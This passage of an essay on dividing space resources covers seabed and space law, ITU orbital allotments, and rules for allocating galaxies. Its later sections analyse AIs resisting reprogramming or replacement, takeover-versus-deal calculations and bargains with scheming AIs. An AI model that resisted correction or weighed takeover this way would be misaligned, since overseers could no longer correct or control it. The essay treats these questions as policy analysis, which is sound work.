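The Authority kept explorers out of each other's way. It has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, many of them for neighbouring sites between Hawaii and Mexico. The military scramble Pardo feared did not happen, though a separate 1971 treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond coastal waters may have helped more than the mining rules.

The system came under strain once companies and governments began to take mining seriously again. Its members could not finish the rules, so The Metals Company turned to the United States, which had not joined and had its own licensing law. If the members had completed the rules in the 1990s, when little was at stake, applicants would at least have had a lawful way to proceed. If the United States had joined, it could not have issued rival permits without breaking its own commitments. Either step alone might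 not have been enough to prevent the strain.

A rush for sites can also start before mining is profitable. In November 2026 the United States held its first auction of seabed mineral leases, for federal waters off American Samoa, where the Authority has no jurisdiction. The Northern Miner's *Court ruling clouds US seabed auction in South Pacific* (2026) reports that the auction remained on schedule even after a judge threw out the fisheries agency's approval of it. Tomassoni (2026), in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, reports that a private company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, about 19 cents an acre. At that price, a site can be worth buying even if it will probably never become a mine. Claims to galaxies might likewise attract speculators long before anyone could build a probe.

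The Authority's members still have some power over companies that mine under American permits. The convention forbids members to recognise rights to minerals taken from the international seabed outside its rules. A mining company needs ships, insurance, processing plants and customers, and many of these are in member states, which could refuse to deal with it. It is uncertain whether those states would turn away cheap nickel and cobalt. Settlers who seized another party's galaxy would not need customers on Earth, so refusing to recognise their claim would not hurt them.

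## The Moon Agreement, the ban on appropriation and reserved orbital slots

Governments banned national ownership of the deep seabed and then created an authority to share out the mining sites. They have also banned national ownership in space, but they have not agreed on a similar authority there. Under Article II of the Outer Space Treaty, no state may appropriate any part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means" (official text from UNOOSA, the UN's space office). The treaty had 116 parties at the start of 2025, including the United States, Russia and China, according to *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025) from the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), where governments negotiate space law. Latvia and Malaysia have joined since.

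### Whether a division would breach the treaty

The drafters of Article II had the Moon and nearby planets in mind, but the wording covers all of space. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, concludes that it applies to other star systems as it does to the Moon, and that neither discovery nor first arrival can justify exclusive use. An agreement that made one galaxy Chinese territory and its neighbour American territory would therefore breach the ban, since Article II has no exception for claims that rivals accept.

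The two governments could instead promise to keep their probes out of each other's half of the galaxies, without claiming to own anything. Eight countries made a similar promise about seabed sites in 1984. A state is free not to launch, so the promise looks lawful, but it would bind only the states that made it. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty gives every state free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so a third country could lawfully send a probe into either half. If the two governments stopped that probe, they would be excluding others from the territory, which is hard to distinguish from appropriating it.

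Amending the Outer Space Treaty would take a majority of its parties, about 60 states, and the amendment would bind only those that accepted it. A new treaty could replace the ban on appropriation if all the existing parties joined. If only some joined, general treaty law would let them change the ban among themselves only if this did not infringe the other parties' rights, as a partition would. A state can withdraw from the treaty on a year's notice, but Haqq-Misra notes that most legal scholars regard it as customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed.

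A lawful division among states would therefore need the agreement of nearly every country. That would slow the negotiations but leave fewer outsiders like those who ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas.

### The Moon Agreement's promise

The Soviet Union sent the UN a draft treaty on the Moon in May 1971, according to an early law review article on the subject by Dula. The UN General Assembly did not adopt a final text, the *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), until December 1979. It also covers the other bodies of the solar system, but nothing beyond, so it would not apply to a division of galaxies. It is still a useful example of an agreement to settle the shares later.

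Article 11 of the Moon Agreement declares the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind, the same status as the deep seabed. No state, company or person may own the ground or the natural resources "in place". The parties promise to set up an international regime for exploiting these resources when exploitation "is about to become feasible".

The agreement does not specify each country's share. One aim of the future regime is an "equitable sharing" of the benefits, with special consideration for both developing countries and countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. A diplomat could use this provision to argue that most of the benefits should go to the poorest countries or to the United States.

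The agreement also does not name anyone to decide when mining is about to become feasible. In 1994 the General Assembly considered whether the text needed revising and left it unchanged. One third of the parties can request a conference on the regime, which takes place if a majority agrees. With the present membership, six countries would have to request it and nine would have to agree. Their decisions would not bind countries outside the agreement.

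It is also unclear whether anyone may mine before the promised talks. American negotiators thought in 1979 that mining was allowed, because they read the words "in place" to mean that minerals can become property once someone has dug them up. The talks might then begin only after the first mines had opened, when the mine owners would have something to lose.

### Why the space powers stayed out

The UN Treaty Collection's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* lists 17 parties, including Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands and Pakistan. France and India signed but never ratified. The United States, Russia and China did neither. Listner, in *Four key points regarding Saudi Arabia’s withdrawal from the Moon Agreement*, thinks their absence crippled the agreement.

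Haqq-Misra attributes the failure largely to Article 11. The first countries to develop spaceflight bear most of the cost, so they resist an obligation to share what they find under the supervision of a new international body. In the United States, the L5 Society, a group of space-settlement enthusiasts, campaigned against the agreement, and the Senate never voted on it. Governments were negotiating the seabed rules in the same years, so opponents could point to compulsory technology transfer and production ceilings as examples of what a Moon regime might contain.

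The agreement has defenders. Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) consider most of the criticism unjustified and observe that almost all of it concerns common heritage. In *Exclusion or Sharing?*, O’Brien (2021) proposes a supplementary agreement to put Article 11 into practice, much as the 1994 agreement did for the seabed. Because the text left the terms open, a government could not rule out the terms it feared, although the critics may well have read too much into the text.

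In January 2023 Saudi Arabia gave a year's notice that it was leaving the Moon Agreement. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement* notes that no state had withdrawn from a UN space treaty before. Saudi Arabia gave no reason. Six months earlier it had signed the Artemis Accords, a US-led set of principles for exploring space, and Finnigan (2023) suggests that it left because of Article 11's restrictions on mining. Listner adds that Saudi Arabia probably wanted to be free to pass its own space-mining law, as its neighbour and rival the United Arab Emirates had done.

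Listner thought that Australia and Mexico, which have also signed the Accords, might also leave the Moon Agreement, but the UN still lists both as parties. NASA (2026) announced that Türkiye, another party, signed the Accords on 31 August 2026. Governments seem able to belong to both agreements while nobody is mining.

### Owning what you extract

A 2015 US law lets American citizens own, use and sell resources they extract from asteroids or elsewhere in space. The law disclaims American sovereignty over the places those resources come from. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have since passed laws that also let companies own what they extract. In April 2020 President Trump issued an executive order that explicitly rejected the Moon Agreement.

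The Artemis Accords, which the United States launched later that year, are not legally binding. Their signatories affirm that extracting resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation", as quoted in Astralytical's *The Rise of the Artemis Accords, The Decline of the Moon Treaty*. The Accords also allow for temporary safety zones around operations, where others should avoid harmful interference. Uzbekistan became the 77th signatory on 19 October 2026 (Shaw, 2026, *NASA Welcomes Uzbekistan as Newest Artemis Accords Signatory*). Russia and China have not signed.

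Extracting resources in space is usually compared to fishing on the high seas, where boats can keep their catch without claiming the sea. The comparison is reasonable for a few tons of lunar ice, but not for the projects that would come before a race to the galaxies. A country whose machines took Mercury apart, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario, could say that it had only extracted resources and had not appropriated the planet, since the planet would no longer exist. Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, states and companies also keep ownership of objects they construct on celestial bodies. A state could therefore end up with all the useful matter in a star system without claiming territory there.

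If governments accepted that reading, Article II would do little to discourage a race, because whoever arrived first could lawfully use everything. The word "inherently" also allows a narrower reading that permits taking a sample but not consuming a whole planet. There is no agreement on where the limit lies.

The historian Zitelmann (2026) would welcome a race because he wants more of space developed. In *What history can teach us about the future of property rights*, he imagines letting whoever first reaches and mines an asteroid own it, and letting whoever starts a settlement on Mars own the surrounding land. He points out that the treaty does not explicitly mention private ownership, and he expects such rights to start "a genuine race" that investors would pay for. This is a good argument if nobody would go otherwise. It is much weaker for galaxies that several parties would eventually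 settle anyway, because the race would mostly determine who gets them.

### The UN talks on space resources

COPUOS set up a working group on the law of space resources in 2022 and gave it five years. Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) said that a "grand bargain" between private business and public policy still seemed within reach. The group has since been drafting recommended principles, which would fall short of a treaty. One sentence in the draft preamble would confirm that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations, but it is in square brackets, which means negotiators have not agreed on it.

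The text on the main legal question, whether extracting resources counts as appropriation, is also in brackets. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) quotes a possible principle that would adopt the Artemis Accords' position that extraction is not inherently appropriation. In October 2025 the group had no common understanding on this and other proposals.

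Steven Freeland, who co-wrote the 2010 defence of the Moon Agreement, chairs the group. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, he reported in April 2026 that members were going through the draft in order, starting with the preamble and definitions, and hoped for consensus by 2027. At the same session, the American delegation said that the world did not need further binding agreements on the fundamental issues in space. The first of six further meetings took place on 24 September 2026 (Ünüvar, 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*).

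If the talks succeed, they will probably produce a set of voluntary principles, more than 55 years after the Soviet draft. Governments would still have to decide how to divide any benefits.

### The claim to the sky above the equator

Governments have gone much further with the geostationary orbit, a ring about 36,000 kilometres above the equator. A satellite there circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same spot and a fixed dish can receive its signal. Satellites that use the same frequencies have to be kept apart, by several degrees according to *The Bogotá Declaration and the Curious Case of Geostationary Orbit*, which also notes that positions over land are especially valuable.

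The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, originally handled these positions on a first-come, first-served basis. Once a country had registered a satellite, later arrivals had to avoid interfering with it. Developing countries feared that the best positions would be taken before they could afford to launch anything.

In December 1976, eight countries on the equator met in Bogotá and claimed the parts of the geostationary orbit above their own territory (*Declaration of the First Meeting of Equatorial Countries*, JAXA, 1976). They argued that the orbit exists only because of Earth's gravity, and so is a natural resource of the countries below it and not part of outer space. Anyone who wanted to keep a satellite above one of these countries would need that country's permission, and satellites already there would have no right to stay.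 The parts above the open sea would be common heritage. They called the existing system a "technological partition" of the orbit, which they considered national appropriation.

That complaint was more convincing than the proposed remedy. The Moon's orbit also depends on Earth's gravity, but nobody thinks that orbit belongs to the countries beneath it. The proposed division would also have favored countries by geographical luck, since most developing countries are not on the equator and would have received no segment of their own.

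Other governments have never accepted the claim. ITU records from the 2015 radio conference show 17 countries, including the United States, Germany and Japan, refusing to recognise it. Colombia repeated the claim in 2024 when it ratified the Outer Space Treaty. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on principles governing the activities of States* lists objections from ten governments in 2025, including the United States and Russia, mostly on the ground that Colombia's statement conflicts with Article II. A government that claimed a galaxy today could expect similar objections.

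### How the ITU reserved a place for everyone

The equatorial countries lost the legal argument, but the demand for guaranteed access had wider support. In 1977 an ITU conference planned satellite television for Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia, and typically gave each country an orbital position and four or five channels. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, the equatorial states declared that the conference's decisions about their segments of the orbit did not bind them. A plan for the Americas followed in 1983.

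In 1988 governments added a worldwide plan for satellites that carry telephone calls and data. It gave every member:

- a position on the orbit;
- a beam covering its national territory;
- 800 megahertz of radio spectrum for signals in each direction.

A country did not need a satellite, or plans to build one, to receive this allotment. Planners could move the assigned orbital position within a set arc to make room for others, and the arc narrowed as the country got closer to launching. A division of galaxies could work the same way, with provisional allotments that become final only when a holder is ready to send a probe.

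The plan also avoids the problem with Article II, because a country has a right to use its position without harmful interference from others but does not own it. Claims to galaxies could take the same form. However, a communications satellite typically wears out after about 15 years and leaves its position empty, whereas settlers might use a galaxy for as long as its stars last. If their right to use it were permanent and exclusive, it would effectively be ownership.

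### Paper satellites and rented slots

The allotments cover only certain frequency bands, and the first-come rule still applies in most of the others. Filing for a position used to cost almost nothing, and governments filed for large numbers of "paper satellites" that nobody had firm plans to build. In *Equitable Access To Space*, Oberst (2002) wrote that the ITU had obviously failed to keep up with them. The agency now charges fees, asks for evidence such as a contract with a manufacturer, and cancels filings if no satellite is operating within seven years.

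Around 1990 the Pacific kingdom of Tonga applied for 16 orbital positions, although it could not have launched a satellite itself. It kept six after other satellite users objected, and offered them for rent at about $2 million a year each. Like Nauru with its seabed sites, Tonga made money by letting foreigners use a right it held only because it was a state. Its case shows that a first-come system can reward whoever files first, even if they have no use for the resource.

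Allotments inside the planned bands also lost value, because of interference. Other countries may add satellites in these bands if the satellites do not interfere too much with the reserved positions. A government that does not object to a proposed satellite in time can count as having agreed to it. Countries without a satellite programme had little reason to employ engineers to read every filing, so interference accumulated. By 2019 the television allotments of dozens of developing countries had deteriorated so badly that an ITU conference let them apply for replacements.

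Owners of distant galaxies might lose their claims in the same way if they had to notice and challenge every encroachment. Treating silence as refusal would be safer, but it would let an owner who had lost interest or no longer existed block everyone else.

Governments have also revised the plans. In 2000 they redrew the television plan for Europe, Africa, Asia and Australasia because digital broadcasting used the spectrum more efficiently, and they gave most countries the equivalent of ten or twelve channels. The added efficiency let countries gain capacity without others losing any. Renegotiating shares of the galaxies would be harder if the total stayed the same.

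### Extending space law to other stars

Haqq-Misra offers three predictions about future space law, based mainly on the Moon Agreement, the Law of the Sea and Antarctica:

- Some or all of the major spacefaring states will oppose any new international organisation with authority over space.
- Not all of them will accept compulsory sharing of resources.
- Too few of them will join any new space treaty for it to matter as international law.

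He calls these a working hypothesis and accepts that any of them could be wrong. Together with the Outer Space Treaty and the physical limits of living in space, they form a test for comparing ways of governing interstellar missions. A proposal does not have to satisfy every part of the test.

An advance division would do badly on the third prediction, since it would need a new treaty or something similar. It might do better on the other two, because states could hold separate claims without handing over income or obeying a new authority, provided they found another way to enforce the agreement.

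The ITU gives some grounds for optimism. Its 194 members, which include every major space power, have accepted binding plans that reserve capacity for countries with no satellites. But they had a special reason to cooperate. Two satellites broadcasting on the same frequency from the same position can ruin each other's signals, so even the strongest country benefits from a shared register. Probes in different galaxies would not interfere with each other, so countries launching them would lack this reason to cooperate.

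Some duties in the existing treaty would be difficult or impossible to carry out at interstellar distances. States must continually supervise their private companies in space, but a message to even the nearest star would take years. States must also let inspectors from other countries visit their installations, which Haqq-Misra thinks may be infeasible for interstellar equipment. He adds that, on a strict reading of the treaty's rules on weapons, interstellar missions could carry no arms. This would be a problem for any division that relied on armed probes to protect its boundaries.

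Haqq-Misra expects voluntary agreements and common practice to fill the gaps, as they did in much of maritime law, where states wrote down rules that sailors already followed. This is plausible for missions to a few nearby stars. It would not work for a race to the galaxies, because customs would develop only through the launches themselves, and the probes might be beyond recall before lawyers could describe a custom.

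### Agreeing later or fixing shares now

| | Moon Agreement | Artemis Accords and national laws | ITU plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is settled in advance | A promise to create a regime | Extracted resources can be owned | A position and frequencies for each country |
| Who takes part | 17 parties, no major space power | 77 signatories to the Accords, without Russia or China | Nearly every country |
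| What a latecomer can expect | An unspecified "equitable" benefit | Whatever others have left | Its allotment, if it has protected it |

A promise to agree later lets negotiators use what is learned in the meantime, but it does little to prevent a race. In the game described earlier, a division discourages early launches because a party that launches early risks losing its assured share. With only a promise to agree later, that party has no share to lose and may even gain by launching, because a party with probes already on the way can expect to do well if the talks fail and can therefore demand more.

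Waiting to negotiate until launches are nearly feasible could also leave too little time. Eight and a half years passed between the Soviet draft and the final Moon Agreement, which did not specify shares. If AI shortened the time between a convincing probe design and the first launch to a year or two, talks that started when launches were "about to become feasible" would probably end too late.

The Moon Agreement did not specify each country's share, but this did not make it easier to accept, because the space powers could not tell how much they might have to give away. Under the ITU's plans, each government could see exactly what it and everyone else would receive, and the leading countries kept the first-come rule for most of the spectrum. A similar bargain over galaxies might reserve a modest fraction for countries that cannot launch and leave the rest first come, first served. It would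 be easier to sign than a complete division, but the leading powers would still race for the unreserved galaxies.

A promise to negotiate would be a better deterrent if it came with default shares, which would take effect unless the parties agreed on something else by a certain date. MacAskill's "if… then" agreements could work this way. Any party that liked the default could refuse every alternative, so choosing the default would be almost as contentious as fixing the shares outright. But the parties would at least choose it before they knew which of them could launch first.

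## Who should hold the claims

A default share needs a named holder. The ITU gives its reserved orbital positions to its member states. Shares of the galaxies could also go to living people, moral or religious outlooks, people not yet born, AI systems, or trustees for animals. Some of these choices would give one person thousands of times as much as another, and some would start a new race before the agreement was signed.

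### Galaxies per person

If 8 billion people split Ord's 20 billion galaxies equally, each person gets 2.5 galaxies, containing 125 billion to 12.5 trillion stars in total. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how people might lose most of the future to AI, counts only about 4 billion galaxies, or one for every two people. If probes left at half the speed of light and then coasted, there would be one galaxy for about every 70 people, and each person would still get about 700 million stars by Ord's lowest star estimate.

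The split is very different if states receive the shares first. The figures in the table are for the case where each government then divides its galaxies equally among its citizens, which a treaty might not require.

| Rule for dividing 20 billion galaxies among states | Per citizen of Tuvalu | Per citizen of the US | Per citizen of China | Per citizen of India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
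| Equally among the 193 UN members | about 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| By share of world GDP | about 1 | about 15 | about 2.4 | about 0.5 |
| Half each to the US and China | 0 | 29 | 7 | 0 |

Equal shares for states would give a Tuvaluan nearly 150,000 times as much as an Indian. They would also reward countries for breaking up. If India broke up into 28 independent countries, Indians would get about 25 times as many galaxies.

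### States as holders

States can sign treaties and control launches from their own territory, so an agreement without them would have nobody to carry it out. They may also be willing to sign before they know who will dominate. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* sketches a future in which the United States and China do this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary on the AI 2040 scenario, gives a similar reason why China might accept joint controls on AI: the country that is behind gains from an enforced tie.

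In practice, whoever rules a state controls its share. A dictator with loyal AI systems might never lose power, and people in that dictator's galaxies would have nowhere to flee and nobody close enough to help. Splitting the universe equally between two governments could therefore be terrible for most people who ever live, even if it prevented a race.

A treaty could reduce this danger by making citizens the holders and governments only their agents. Citizens could take their claims with them if they emigrated, or choose another agent to settle their galaxies. But this would work best in countries where people can already leave and sue their government. A dictator who controlled the launchers could ignore citizens' claims, so the other parties would have to make respecting those claims a condition of letting that country launch probes.

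### Living people as holders

An equal share for every living person is easy to state, and nobody has to prove they deserve it. It also gives 8 billion people something to lose if the agreement fails. People who never chose to live through the development of superintelligence might reasonably see a share as compensation for the risk.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that, for most of the kinds of preferences it considers, spreading power widely and helping people to coordinate both increase spending on goals that everyone shares. Suppose a thousand people own one galaxy each. A galaxy spent on your own projects is worth 1 to you, and a galaxy that anyone spends on the shared goal is worth 0.01 to you. Acting alone, you would spend your galaxy on your own projects and get 1. If all thousand people agree to spend their galaxies on the shared goal, each gets 10. Someone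 who owned all thousand galaxies would get 1,000 from private projects and only 10 from the shared goal, so they would ignore the shared goal. Forethought points out that people could also agree on something bad or worthless.

The main difficulty is that a baby born the day before the census would get 2.5 galaxies, while one born the day after would get none. Parents could pass on some of their claims, but a child's share would then depend on how many siblings it had and whether its parents had sold their claims. The alternative is to reserve some galaxies for future people.

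### People not yet born

Nearly everyone who ever lives in the reachable galaxies will be born after the agreement is signed, which is a strong reason to give future people most of the resources. But they cannot hold claims in the ordinary way, because nobody knows who or how many they will be, and both depend on how the galaxies are used. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the book's estimate that the accessible resources could support at least 10<sup>58</sup> simulated human lives. If every possible life counted equally, today's 8 billion people would be entitled to less than one part in 10<sup>48</sup> of the resources.

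Keeping galaxies in reserve avoids the need to identify who will own them. The AI Futures Project has suggested releasing 10% of the resources now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. How long a reserve lasts depends on how much each person gets. If every living person and every newborn got one galaxy, the 12 billion left after the living had received theirs would run out in about 90 years at the present rate of some 130 million births a year. If each person got a million stars instead, the stars in even Ord's lowest count would last more than seven million years.

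A reserve also needs a manager, and future people cannot dismiss a bad one. Whoever controls the reserve when a portion is due to be released could keep that portion, so the reserve might only postpone the race. Spreading control among many holders would make this harder, but future people would still have no vote.

### Value systems as holders

A value system here means a moral or religious outlook that holds a claim in its own right. Perhaps no one alive today will ever reach a remote galaxy, so the settlers' values will matter more there than who holds the claim. Dividing the galaxies among value systems would also make the trades that MacAskill and Moorhouse hope for easy to arrange.

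Outlooks have no membership lists or agreed spokesmen. If each got an equal share, a church that split in two would double its holdings, and people who enjoy cruelty could also apply for a share. Somebody would have to decide which outlooks qualified, and that decision might matter more than how the galaxies were divided.

It seems better to give the claims to people and let them pledge their shares to whatever they believe in. Each outlook then gets the shares its supporters pledge, so it gains nothing by splitting. Astral Codex Ten expects something like this in *Plan A*, where countries, or the companies and people in them, give AIs their own values and the AIs bargain to settle conflicts. A small group would start with little but could still gain by trading.

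### Trustees for animals and other minds

Animals can suffer from what settlers do but cannot bargain for a share of the galaxies. Courts already appoint guardians for children, who can't represent themselves, and in 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two guardians to act for it. A treaty could likewise give trustees a share to manage for animals, or for digital minds that nobody has yet recognised as conscious.

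Trustees for animals could protect only the animals in their own galaxies. If a settler elsewhere bred billions of animals in misery, a well-run reserve a billion light-years away would not help them. The trustees would also have to guess what animals want, and might end up pursuing their own moral views while claiming to act for the animals.

Animals therefore probably need a rule against cruelty in every claim more than they need a claim of their own. *Carving up the future* proposes one candidate, a ban on designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering. It says it is far too soon to divide the solar system, but expresses the hope that nearly everyone could agree to this ban. Trustees might still be useful as inspectors with the right to bring complaints. Forethought suggests taxes as another way to pay for impartial moral aims, and taxes would not require a separate territory.

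### Property for AI systems

One reason to give AIs a share is that they may turn out to have interests that matter morally. A separate reason, which Salib and Goldstein rely on in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, is that giving AIs property may make them less dangerous.

They consider an AI that can plan for itself and has somewhat different goals from the company that owns it. The company wants to reprogram or replace the AI, because one that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less to it than one that shares 80%. The AI expects this and has a reason to resist, which gives people a stronger reason to stop it. As in the race to launch, each side does better by attacking, whether or not the other attacks, although both would prefer peace.

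Threats of punishment barely change the AI's choice, since it already expects people to switch it off. A right not to be switched off is hard to make credible, because people could withdraw it later, and it benefits the AI only at people's expense. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs the basic rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then offer a cure for a cancer in return for computing power to use as it liked. Each such trade benefits both sides, and the prospect of billions more makes peace more valuable to them than winning a conflict.

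This is a better argument for letting AIs own things than for promising them galaxies. Salib and Goldstein say that people and AIs could not credibly sign a single contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach nobody would be left to sue. A promise of galaxies is much closer to that contract than to a long series of small trades. Trade might also stop being worthwhile once AIs do everything far better than people. In an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, one of its two authors concedes this but expects gains from trade to last much longer than most people assume. An AI's time could become so valuable that it would gain by leaving lesser tasks to humans, even if it could do them better.

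### Promising AIs part of the universe

*Honorable AI* proposes finding an AI that keeps its promises even in extreme situations and making a bargain with it. The AI would prevent anyone from building another human-level AI for a thousand years, while interfering with human life as little as possible. It would then divide the universe roughly equally with humanity.

Whether such an offer is large enough depends on what the AI wants. Suppose an AI values resources in direct proportion to their amount. It thinks a takeover would succeed with probability *p* and give it everything, while a failed one would leave it with nothing. If people promise it a share *s*, and it thinks they will pay with probability *q*, it prefers the deal only if

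*s* × *q* > *p*.

*Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* considers a case where people offer an AI half of all future resources. There might be a 50% chance they would follow through, and the AI might halve that again because it can't fully trust its evidence. The offer is then worth 12.5% of the universe to the AI, enough to outweigh a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success but not one with a 20% chance. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) notes that if a takeover has a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer more than half the universe even if the AI trusted them completely. An AI with that much might soon be able to seize the rest.

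An AI would accept a smaller share of the galaxies if people made the offer early. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs with less than a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. At the same level of trust, such an AI would accept a little over 4%. That is still about 800 million galaxies, and companies don't own any galaxies to offer. A contributor to the discussion of *Being honest with AIs* argues that the share offered to an AI would need a cap, because an AI that gave up an 80% chance of taking over could not expect a company to give it 80% of everything. States dividing the galaxies would have more authority than a company to reserve a share for AIs, though the AIs would still have to believe that governments would keep their word.

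Redwood Research also suggests how an AI could hold property without being a legal person. The AI company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI. Most of the money would probably stay invested until people could check whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI could then choose how to spend it, for example on running copies of itself or launching self-replicating probes.

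Forethought would rather build AIs that do not need such large offers. It recommends training them to value extra wealth less and less, for example according to

*u*(*w*) = 1 − e<sup>−α*w*</sup>,

where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars and α measures how quickly its interest in more money fades. With α at 0.01, an AI that sees a 50% chance of taking over the universe and a 51% chance of being paid would cooperate for about $394 in total, or roughly 10 cents a day. If it puts the chance of payment at 90%, about $81 is enough. But if it thinks payment is less likely than a successful takeover, no sum will do.

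Promises of galaxies are unnecessary for AIs with modest wants and hard to make credible to AIs whose wants have no limit. The best candidates are in between. *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs* mentions AIs that want a fairly large part of the universe but care little about getting more. It also expresses hope about AIs that disagree among themselves, because they would find it hard to trust each other too.

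*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the dangers of superintelligence, opposes bargaining of this kind. It argues that an AI probably won't value promise-keeping for its own sake, so once powerful it would have no reason to leave humanity the agreed fraction. This objection is a serious problem for the bargain in *Honorable AI*, which would give the AI enormous power for a thousand years before the division. The objection matters less for Redwood Research's deals, in which an AI does something useful while still weak, such as revealing that its goals are not what its developers intended.

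None of this requires AIs to be conscious. Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs only need to act as if they can make deals. If they have feelings, people would also have a moral reason to offer them something.

### When holders can copy themselves

Under an equal split per person, a digital person could quickly gain a larger share by copying themselves. Someone who made a billion copies before the census would get about 11% of the galaxies, more than 2 billion of them, and someone who made 8 billion copies would get half. Others would have to copy themselves too or see their shares shrink. The number of copies a person could run would depend on how much computing power they owned, so a rule meant to treat everyone equally would end up dividing the galaxies by wealth.

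The simplest way to stop people from copying themselves to gain more claims is to hold the census before anyone can copy a mind. Ordinary births are a much smaller problem, although a rich person could already use surrogates to have dozens of children. But copies made after the census would have no claim of their own, and some of them may be as conscious as the original. To provide for them, the treaty could treat a person and all their copies as one holder, and require anyone who makes a copy to give it enough of their own claim to live on.

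This works until copies change. Two copies who have lived apart for a thousand years may have less in common than two siblings, and a person could make a "child" that differed from them only slightly. Judges would have to distinguish copying from having children. If only the original share is at stake, their mistakes would be tolerable, because calling a copy a child does not bring in any more galaxies. But if every new child gets a share from the reserve, people could gain galaxies by passing off copies as children.

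The same question arises with AIs from the start, since a developer can run many instances of one trained model. Forethought considers whether people should pay the model once or pay each instance. One payment will satisfy all the instances if they care about each other's wealth as much as their own, but each will need its own payment if they don't care about each other's wealth at all. Forethought recommends paying every instance. That is affordable at 10 cents a day, but giving every instance a galaxy would soon use up the supply.

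### Equality, wealth, power, contribution and need

Several rules could set each candidate holder's share, and dividing the galaxies in proportion to existing wealth would disturb rich people least. The poorest half of humanity owns roughly 2% of the world's wealth, so those 4 billion people would get about one galaxy for every ten of them. Supporters can argue that people with wealth and influence might otherwise block the agreement. But according to *Dos Capital*, today's investors can end up owning galaxies only if people remain the main owners of capital, governments indefinitely refrain from much redistribution, and everyone respects private property at unlimited scale. *On Owning Galaxies* says that expecting this shows a huge lack of imagination.

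The case for dividing claims by bargaining power rests more on a prediction about which agreements would last than on a moral principle. A party that could take 70% of the galaxies by force is unlikely to keep an agreement that gives it 10%. But this rule rewards people for being dangerous, and it would give nothing to animals and future people, who cannot bargain.

Dividing the galaxies by contribution sounds fairer than dividing them by existing power. AI 2040's epilogue gives 10% of the resources to people who behaved altruistically. But somebody would have to measure altruism, and people would then do whatever scored well. The countries and companies that build the first probes could also argue that they had contributed most, and the galaxies would again go to those who already have power.

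Human beings need very little of a galaxy, and a strict rule of need would give nearly everything to digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that such minds could have superhumanly strong claims to resources, partly because manufacturers could produce them in vast numbers. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* uses the term "super-beneficiaries" for minds that get far more well-being from the same resources than people do. Under a rule of need, anyone could increase their side's entitlement by building more of these minds. A guaranteed minimum for each existing person would limit both effects without denying that digital minds matter.

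### Competing before the signing

A rule tied to wealth or power at the date of signing makes both worth fighting over beforehand. A standard economic model of contests shows how much this could cost. Two parties compete for galaxies worth 100 in total, and each gets a share equal to its part of their combined spending on wealth or weapons. If one spends *x* and the other *y*, the first ends up with

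100*x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

When both parties spend 25, neither can do better by spending more or less. They split the galaxies equally and each is left with 25, compared with the 30 each would have had by racing in the earlier game. An agreement can therefore leave the parties worse off than the race it prevents, if they know long enough in advance that bargaining power will determine the shares. With ten parties, each spends 9 to win a share of 10.

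The model overstates the loss when the spending produces something useful, such as factories, and understates it when the spending is dangerous. People who expect to keep whatever they own when superintelligence arrives have a reason to take reckless bets and to oppose safety measures that might delay their gains.

One remedy is to apply the rule to only part of the total. If the parties divide 90% of the galaxies equally and compete for the remaining 10%, each spends 2.5 instead of 25. Another is to use figures from a past year, since nobody can now improve them. The parties would then argue about which year to use. China produced about 4% of the world's output in 2000 and produces about 17% now, so it would be unlikely to accept the earlier date. But an argument over dates would use far fewer resources than an arms race, provided nobody expects a later government to reopen it.

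### Claimants who always want more

Arguing about shares may seem pointless when there is so much to share. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that the total is so large that tiny fractions of it could satisfy most human wants. Giving every living person a million stars would use less than 0.001% of the reachable stars, even on Ord's lowest count. Someone who values each tenfold increase in wealth equally would also be fairly easy to satisfy. If there are 10<sup>22</sup> stars in reach, going from one star to a millionth of the total gives that person 16 of the 22 tenfold increases between owning one star and owning them all.

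People with modest wants have little reason to race. In the earlier game, a party that needs only 10 of the 100 gets that much even if it waits while its rival races. The agreement has to restrain the people who want more, and more than 99.999% of the stars remain for them to fight over after every modest want has been met.

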